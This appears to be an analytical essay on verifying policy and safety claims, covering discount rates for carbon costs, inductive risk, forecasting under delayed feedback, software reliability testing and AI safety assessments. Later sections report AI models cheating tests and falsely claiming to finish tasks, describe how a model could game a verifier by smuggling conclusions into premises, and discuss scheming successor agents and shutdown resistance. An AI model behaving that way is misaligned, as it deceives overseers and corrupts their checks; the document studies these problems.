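American officials have had to choose a discount rate to calculate the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm done by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the official figures have changed.

| Estimate | Harm counted | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
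|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency group, 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 (2007 dollars) |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2019 | United States only | 7% and 3% | $1 and $8 (2016 dollars) |
| Interagency group, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% and 1.5% | $140 and $380 (2020 dollars) |

The figures for 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a ton emitted in 2030. The rows are hard to compare with each other because the methods changed along with the discount rates. The 2019 figures are low partly because EPA counted only harm inside the United States, which is a choice about whose losses matter. The two figures in the last row are easier to compare because EPA used the same approach for both. Lowering the rate by one percentage point made the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide 2.7 times as high.

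Since 2025, federal policy has been to avoid such figures. That January, President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. In May, the White House's acting regulatory chief told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on emissions, in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He expected "few to none" exceptions. The guidance revoked a Biden-era figure of $190 per ton, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025).

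Clark justified the instruction by saying that the estimates are too uncertain, and that setting them against firmer costs would mislead the public. He listed eight sources of uncertainty, including how far human emissions are changing the climate, how fast economies and populations will grow, and which discount rates to use. Better science could reduce the uncertainty about the climate, and economic growth can eventually be measured. But much of the disagreement about discount rates is about values, so further research would not remove it.

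Analysts who leave the figure out are still choosing a value. If they add up a regulation's costs and benefits in dollars and omit climate damage, the total is the same as if they had valued the damage at zero, which is lower than any figure in the table. An agency can still report emissions in tons alongside the dollar total, and officials can give them whatever weight they like, but the analysis then doesn't show how much weight they gave.

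In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and with it the emission standards for vehicles. In September, it repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), this repeal takes effect on 16 November and relies largely on findings about technology and cost.

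EPA (2026) estimates that the September repeal will save up to $310 billion. Ignoring inflation and timing, that equals the harm from 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide at EPA's 2023 price of $140 a ton, or from 0.8 billion tons at $380. If the repeal added 1.5 billion tons, the savings would exceed the harm at $140 a ton and fall short of it at $380. An overseer could therefore verify the savings and the tons exactly and still not know whether the repeal was a good idea, because the answer depends on which price is used.

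### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect judgements that look purely factual. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis inductive risk.

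The threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose a claim is true with probability p. Let L₁ be the loss from accepting it if it is false, and L₂ the loss from rejecting it if it is true. The expected loss from accepting the claim is (1 − p)L₁, and the expected loss from rejecting it is pL₂. Accepting is better when

(1 − p)L₁ < pL₂

which rearranges to

p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Suppose a verifier gives each of three claims a 95% chance of being true. The losses in the table are invented.

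| Claim | L₁ compared with L₂ | Threshold | Accept at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new bus timetable has shortened journeys | Equal | 0.50 | Yes |
| This batch of belt buckles is sound | 4 times as large | 0.80 | Yes |
| This drug contains no lethal dose of the toxin | 99 times as large | 0.99 | No |

The evidence is equally strong in all three cases, but only the first two claims pass. The threshold can also be very low. If engineers suspect that a dam is about to fail, and ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation, they should call for an evacuation even if the probability of failure is just over 1%.

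A verifier with a fixed pass mark contains a value judgement. A pass mark of 0.9 is right only if wrongly accepting a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Measuring a verifier by its accuracy also involves a value judgement, because accuracy counts both mistakes equally, which corresponds to a pass mark of 0.5.

Disagreement about how bad a mistake would be matters less in mathematics than in policy, because the evidence in mathematics is usually stronger. If a proof checker raises the probability that a theorem is true to 0.9999, people can accept the theorem whether their threshold is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. Policy claims tend to have probabilities of 0.6 or 0.8, where a reasonable change in the losses assigned to mistakes can reverse the decision.

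The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever has to act on it decide. Likewise, a verifier's score of 0.95 is more useful than a verdict of "correct", because overseers can require a higher score for drugs than for belt buckles. This works only if about 95% of the claims with that score are true, and checking that takes many claims with known answers.

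Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has still accepted that the evidence supports that number. Heather Douglas developed this objection in 2000, using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers at different times and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting the borderline growths as malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as benign. The pathologists had to classify these growths before anyone could calculate a probability, and their choice risked either overstating or understating the danger.

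They could have reported a range, with one figure that includes the borderline growths and one that doesn't. Gregor Betz, who defends the ideal of value-free science, recommends this kind of hedging. It works well for a few slides. But an analyst makes hundreds of small decisions, as the teams studying immigration did, and carrying every alternative through may make the range too wide to be useful. Annotators who label reasoning steps face the same decisions. Lightman and colleagues let their annotators mark a step as neutral, but somebody then had to decide whether a neutral step should count in a solution's favour.

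Deciding whether an effect is too small to matter requires a threshold. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests mainly on the argument that Congress never gave the agency this power. It also cites modelling in which eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the measurement error. EPA concludes that regulating those emissions would be futile. A critic could accept the modelling and reject the conclusion, because harm too small to detect in a global average may still be large when added up over billions of people. A verifier could check the modelled temperature change, but not whether it is small enough to ignore.

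### Checking everything except the premises

One response to the dilemma is conditional checking, in which the analyst states the premises and values and the verifier checks everything else. An analyst could write that the sea defences are worth building if the discount rate is below about 3.6%, the rate at which a trillion dollars in 100 years is worth $30 billion today. Both analysts can accept that statement, and a program can confirm it. Rittel and Webber allowed for something like this when they wrote that "optimal solutions" make no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

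Conditional checking still covers a good deal of policy reasoning. A verifier can catch an analyst who discounts the damage at 1.4% but the cost of maintaining the sea wall at 7%, or who assumes rapid growth in one chapter and slow growth in another. It can also check factual claims whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, Clark claims in his memo that no Supreme Court precedent known to the White House's regulatory office or EPA requires agencies to quantify greenhouse gas emissions. A lawyer can look for such a precedent regardless of their views on climate change.

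The method can also show that a disagreement doesn't affect the decision. A measure that cuts emissions for $100 a ton is worthwhile at both of EPA's 2023 prices, so an overseer who accepts that range doesn't need to choose a rate. A measure that costs $200 a ton is worthwhile only at the higher price.

The AI forecasters might agree on a policy in the same way. They also estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. Suppose that going without precautions that turn out to be needed is 500 times as bad as taking unnecessary ones. By the same calculation as for the dam, precautions are worth taking above a probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%, and both medians are well above that. One sceptic argued similarly during the project that a 1% chance and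 a 25% chance of such an event should lead to the same policy. But if the ratio is 50 instead of 500, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the two groups would disagree on policy again.

In that example, much still depends on which premises an overseer is willing to consider. The measure that costs $100 a ton passes at both prices from 2023 and fails at both prices from 2019. Somebody has to decide which estimates are reasonable enough to include, and the verifier can't derive that decision from the conditional statements it has checked.

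A harder problem is that people can accept the same premise and still disagree about what follows from it. This does not happen with the discount rate, because once the rate is stated, the rest is arithmetic. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their forecasters to assume that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and then re-estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ten participants thought this growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Both groups were divided. Some participants argued that such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

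Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such differences can arise when forecasters start from the same premise but fill in the rest of the scenario differently. If they assume that an AI has resisted being shut down, those who already fear AI may picture it defying governments, while those who don't may picture a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. An analyst could state more premises to pin the scenario down, but nobody can list them all, as with the exceptions to the speed-limit argument.

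Conditional checking would also be easy to exploit in training. If a verifier rewards any conclusion that follows from its stated premises, a model can earn a high score by moving the disputed part of the argument into the premises. For example, it could assume that the sea defences will never fail and that the money has no better use, then validly conclude that the government should build them. To prevent this, the verifier would have to judge whether the premises are reasonable, and a panel of judges may agree about that only because they share the same values.

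Governments often fix the premises by rule, and a verifier can then check whether an agency has followed the rule. The White House's 2003 guidance for regulators set default discount rates of 3% and 7%, and the 2023 revision recommended 2% for long-term effects. In 2025, Trump ordered agencies to return to the 2003 guidance. A verifier trained on analyses that followed the 2023 version would mark a newer one wrong for using 3%, even if neither set of analysts made a mistake. This is a simple example of concept shift, a change in what counts as a correct answer.

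## Delayed and missing feedback

Policy memos also contain forecasts, many of which will eventually turn out right or wrong. But those outcomes can't help train a verifier if they become known only after the developer has finished training it.

Suppose a city is considering free preschool for every four-year-old, and its analysts make four kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | Answer arrives after | Rounds of feedback in two years |
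|---|---|---|
| How many families will apply in a month | One month | 24 |
| Whether a year's spending will stay within budget | One year | 2 |
| Whether the children will do better at school at 14 | Ten years | 0 |
| Whether they will be healthier in their fifties | Fifty years | 0 |

A developer with two years to build a verifier gets labels only for the first two kinds. The others appear in neither the training data nor the held-out test, so this is a case of selective labels with no overlap. The missing labels are about how the children turn out, which is why the programme exists.

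Some long-range questions resolve early, but the early answers are a misleading sample. Suppose the developer asks whether each of 100 old bridges will collapse within 50 years, and two collapse in the first two years. Every known answer is "yes", because a "no" takes the full 50 years. The developer could instead use all 100 bridges to estimate a yearly risk of about 1%, which compounds to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, over 50 years. This estimate assumes the risk stays constant, but bridges weaken with age.

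### When feedback produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied skilled decisions by firefighters and nurses. They worked together for several years to find out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

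Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders get feedback every day but have no valid cue to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The preschool analysts may have good early signs of how children will do at 14, but they have to wait ten years to find out whether they read those signs correctly.

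Professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein note that financial and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". This mix makes them overconfident, and their confidence doesn't show where their skill ends. An overseer could make the same mistake by treating a verifier's accuracy on one-month questions as evidence of its accuracy on ten-year ones.

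The paper is about human intuition, but a verifier has some advantages over a person. It can learn from many more cases than a nurse sees in a career and apply weak cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, in which mechanical rules did better than clinicians in 63 and worse in eight. But they add that building such a rule requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. A developer working on ten-year questions lacks the outcome and can't count on stable conditions.

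### Outcomes that waiting can't supply

If a city opens preschools, nobody can see how the same children would have done without them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives this lack of a comparison as one reason forecasting tournaments, which score people's predictions against what happens, have contributed little to policy debates.

An organiser might try to get around the problem by asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the answers may not equal the effect of masks, because a government is more likely to require them when many people are dying. A forecaster who is certain that masks save lives may therefore still predict more deaths with a mandate. For the same reason, a verifier trained on what happened under each policy could wrongly learn that masks kill people.

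A forecast can also change what it predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Conversely, if officials act on a warning about an epidemic and prevent it, the warning can look like a false alarm in the record.

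Sometimes the thing being judged has changed by the time the results arrive. If a city tests an AI tutor and follows the pupils for five years, the company will probably have replaced the underlying model several times before the study ends. The results will be accurate for the version tested, but that version will no longer be on sale. Other outcomes are too dangerous to wait for.

### Moving to Opportunity

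A randomised experiment can estimate what would have happened on average without a policy, because the control group does not receive it. The outcome that matters can still take decades to appear.

Between 1994 and 1998, the American housing department ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity in five large cities. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) reports that the experiment involved about 4,600 families living in high-poverty public housing. A lottery gave some families a voucher they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods and others an ordinary housing voucher. The control group received neither.

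The government published evaluations in 2003 and 2011. Parents in the voucher groups felt safer and had better mental health, but the evaluations found little effect on the earnings of parents or older children.

Chetty and colleagues then used tax records to follow the children into their mid-twenties. Those who were under 13 when their families used the low-poverty voucher had incomes $3,477 a year higher than the control group's average of $11,270, a gain of 31%. They were also more likely to attend college and less likely to become single parents. The effects on children who moved as adolescents were slightly negative, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

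The early evaluators could not have found the gain in income, because it went to the younger children, whose earnings nobody could measure yet. A child who was eight in 1996 was 15 when the first evaluation came out and 23 when the second did. At first, evaluators could measure earnings only for the parents and the older children, and moving did little for the earnings of either group.

A verifier trained in 2005, with the first evaluation as its answer key, would have learned to mark down any argument that moving to a better neighbourhood raises earnings. That would have been right for the parents but wrong for the young children, and a held-out test based on the same evaluation would not have revealed the error. An overseer relying on the verifier might have rejected a policy that, according to Chetty and colleagues, could eventually produce a positive return for taxpayers.

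Researchers who divide a disappointing result by age can find a pattern by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the gains were smaller for children who were older when they moved, which fits other evidence that the number of years spent in a better neighbourhood matters. However, this is still one experiment.

### Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

If people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well, an overseer could use their short-range records to decide whom to trust on long-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years, others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

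The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so using only the most accurate forecasters' estimates would not clearly raise or lower the estimated risk of catastrophe.

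This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. The 38 questions may also have been a poor measure of skill. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules predict both well.

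The forecasters did badly where things changed quickly. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also expected too much progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. Which group looks better depends partly on which questions happened to resolve first, and the next set resolves in 2030.

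In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked about changes to national borders. After the last of these periods ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

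On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average squared error was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, as their error was 0.097 and the generalists' was 0.092. Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons also grew with the length of the forecast. At 25 years, the specialists' AUROC was 0.97 and the generalists' was 0.89.

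Kahneman and Klein described long-term political forecasting as an environment with practically no valid cues. The nuclear results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some subjects, although Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They also found that accuracy fell faster on the subject where expertise gave no advantage in shorter forecasts. If that pattern holds generally, a good short-range record is some evidence about long-range judgement on the same subject, but not on others.

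The evidence for this is thin. Only four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. The specialists' advantage also depends on how history turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls extending track-record methods to long-range questions "an open problem". One of the 1997 questions, whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, will stay unresolved until 2097 unless someone uses one before then.

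### Surrogate outcomes

Developers who can't wait for an outcome can use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. For example, doctors use blood pressure to predict whether a drug will prevent strokes. Developers learn from old cases how the surrogate relates to the final outcome, then use that relationship to predict outcomes for new cases.

Let A be the action taken, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome. The method assumes that

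P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Once you know the surrogate, knowing which action someone took must tell you nothing more about the outcome. This condition fails if the action affects the outcome by some route the surrogate doesn't measure. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome in the old cases must also hold in the new ones.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

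Surrogates can also miss a benefit. Early research on Moving to Opportunity found no improvement in children's test scores, so a forecast based on scores would have missed the gain in adult income among those who moved young. College attendance, which did rise, would have been a better surrogate, but an eight-year-old was still ten years from college. Surrogates closer to the final outcome tend to be more reliable but take longer to observe.

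For some questions, such as the risk of an AI catastrophe, nobody has found a good surrogate. One of the best cruxes in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring scores a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If one group expects the other to research the question carefully, its members' best strategy is to research it carefully too.

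Forecasters could also win by all giving the same lazy answer, for example that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, the careful answer is the only stable one if at least one forecaster always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 online participants, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group could win a prize for predictions close to the real outcome, the second for predictions close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered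 the whole range of values that participants thought possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

The panel's own prizes, however, depended on the real outcomes, which gave it a reason to forecast accurately. For a question about 2100, neither group would have that incentive. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that their recommendations hold up in hindsight, but agreement alone doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

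The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose the panel's median probability of an AI winning a gold medal was the superforecasters' 2.3%, and one forecaster said 50%.

| Forecast | Squared error against the outcome | Squared error against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the worse forecast. Karger and colleagues address the concern about bias by recruiting people with excellent records, whom others can expect to be well calibrated. But those records come from short-range questions, so the method depends on short-range skill carrying over to long-range ones. A developer who rewarded two verifiers for predicting each other's scores would face the same problem, especially if both had learned from the same answer keys.

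### Backtests

A developer who has only two years can still get labels for ten-year questions by running a backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes are already known. The developer trains a model only on text written before 2016, asks it questions from 2016 about the next ten years, and compares its answers with what had happened by 2026.

The first assumption is that no later information reaches the model. A single article about Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests would give away the answer to a 1997 question about whether Pakistan will test a nuclear weapon. The questions themselves can also leak information. If someone in 2026 writes a question for the 2016 model about whether a coronavirus will close the world's schools, the choice of topic is a strong hint.

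The questions in Tetlock's study avoid this because the researchers wrote them in 1988 and 1997. But usable old questions are scarce. Open Philanthropy found that many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to score, and that others may depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more. Even a well-written set may contain very few surprises. Of the 21 countries on the 1997 list of possible nuclear powers, two declared themselves nuclear powers in the next 25 years, so a model that answered "no" every time would get about 90% of the questions right.

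The second assumption is that the future will resemble the test period. A verifier that learned to rely on steady trends would have done well on many questions from the 2022 tournament and badly on those about AI progress. A backtest also measures a different model from the one the overseer will use. A model limited to text from before 2016 has less training data than a current one, and to backtest a fifty-year question, the developer would need a model trained on nothing written since 1976.

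## Safety claims and the limits of testing

A safety claim is a forecast that something will not happen. An airline that relies on a flight computer assumes the computer won't cause a crash in decades of flying, in any weather and with any combination of faults, including combinations nobody has thought of. One crash would refute the claim, but no number of safe flights can prove it. A developer who calls an AI model safe to deploy makes the same kind of claim, though millions of users will send the model requests that the developer can only partly foresee.

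### What a clean record supports

Suppose a model causes harm with probability p each time somebody uses it, and one use doesn't affect another. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If a 5% chance counts as surprising, the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

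| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A million clean trials are too few to show that a model fails no more than once in a million, because a model with exactly that failure rate would pass them all 37% of the time. The tester needs three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. Even at that failure rate, a service that handled 100 million requests a day could cause harm 100 times a day.

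The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is the overlap problem again. If the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, the model might fail on every such request. Its overall failure rate could then be about 1%, or 10,000 times the reported bound. Somebody must also recognise each failure, which is easy when a computer crashes but hard when a model gives subtly bad advice.

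### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement of this kind is aviation's rule that a critical system should cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this number as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

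A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analyzed a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ten copies of the system running at once, about as many as most budgets allow, would take an average of 114,155 years to produce the first failure.

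Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester should expect after t₀ hours without a failure, if the tester knew nothing about the software beforehand. The chance of a further t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A tester who wants a 95% chance of one failure-free year needs to observe 19 failure-free years first. Any stronger conclusion depends on what the tester already believed about the software, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

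One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation requirement, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers usually find frequent faults first, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

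Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Researchers tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer. A tester could run such a system for a century, see no shared failure, and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

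### What aviation uses instead

Certifiers of airliner software therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate. The guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined state that methods for estimating software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. They give instructions on good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice doesn't show that a program is reliable enough. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

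Much of the case that an aircraft is safe rests on its design. Engineers keep critical functions simple, separate them from everything else, and change as little as possible from a design that has already flown. They can also prove mathematically that a design has certain properties, but the proof covers only a formal description of the design, which may leave out something that matters in flight.

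Service experience adds evidence after approval. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if a system never failed in that time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the permitted rate. A good service record can also end suddenly. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

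Engineers can also rely less on the software. British guidance for nuclear plants said nobody should assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must have a separate safety system. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what a model can do without a person's approval.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulation might be unrealistic, and the program that marked the results might not recognise a failure. They also disagreed with some engineers who had used the 1993 paper to argue that certifiers were right not to ask for numbers. In their view, a calculation that shows how little anyone knows about a system before it enters service is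 useful to the people deciding whether to accept the risk.

### Assessing the next AI model

Testers of an AI model also may not know which behaviour would count as evidence of danger. Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In the plan they consider, AI agents study their successors, and each round ends with an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

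Some of this work consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. The rest are fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People can't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, for example, but they recognise a bus when they see one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues place two central parts of a safety assessment in this group.

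One task is deciding what a proxy shows. A researcher can count how often a model lies on an honesty test, but must then judge what the count implies about a more powerful model in situations the test didn't cover. The other task is combining many findings whose errors may be connected, as in the example of the ten rat studies. Ten papers may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in such work could escape reviewers even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The main reason is that developers train AI agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others. For example, if a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, training on that reviewer's approval would discourage obvious errors much more than subtle ones.

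| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| After training | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In these invented figures, the reviewer finds 88% fewer errors after training, but the number it misses falls by only 44%, so the reviewer would overestimate how much the work has improved.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. In an example from the paper, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, so the model being tested can learn the test's purpose from the file name. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to read carefully. Later arguments may use concepts that no human reviewer understands.

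In most fields, people eventually discover mistakes when an experiment fails or a product breaks. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overoptimistic assessment of a powerful AI could lead a developer to deploy it before anyone finds the error, with potentially catastrophic results. Safe deployment also depends on a chain of assessments. If each of ten assessments has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

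Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without running experiments, but they cite some measurements of current models. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Testers caught these failures, so the figures can't show how many errors escape review or whether human research contains fewer. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out, such as backtests on research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff.

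### The scores and the rating

Developers already publish simpler safety assessments called system cards, which accompany new models and describe their test results and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Yet Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures of alignment. It took fewer risky actions on its own initiative, was harder to misuse, made up fewer facts and flattered users less. It did slightly worse on a few measures, including resistance to harmful instructions from the company or person who sets it up.

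An outsider with access to the tests could check the scores by rerunning the tests on both models. Nobody can check the risk rating that way, because it concerns what the model might do in untested situations. The rating combines the scores with judgements about how relevant the tests are, what harm the model could do, and how well the developer's safeguards would work.

A new model can score better on safety tests and still pose a higher risk. If it misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but can do five times as much harm when it does, the expected harm is 2.5 times as large. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi argues that this is the general trend, with capabilities improving faster than alignment techniques.

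In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already judged to be very low. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Littlewood and Strigini analysed arguments of this type. If each new product has the same unknown chance of meeting its safety requirement, and all n earlier products have met it, the estimated chance for the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for a system that could cause a disaster. Anthropic has much more evidence than a count of past successes, but it still has to judge which similarities between two models matter.

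The rating can also change without any change in the scores. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and attributed the increase to uncertainty. This seems sensible, since a surprise is a reason to trust one's own arguments less. But no formula determines how much less, and another company might have kept the old rating after the same incidents.

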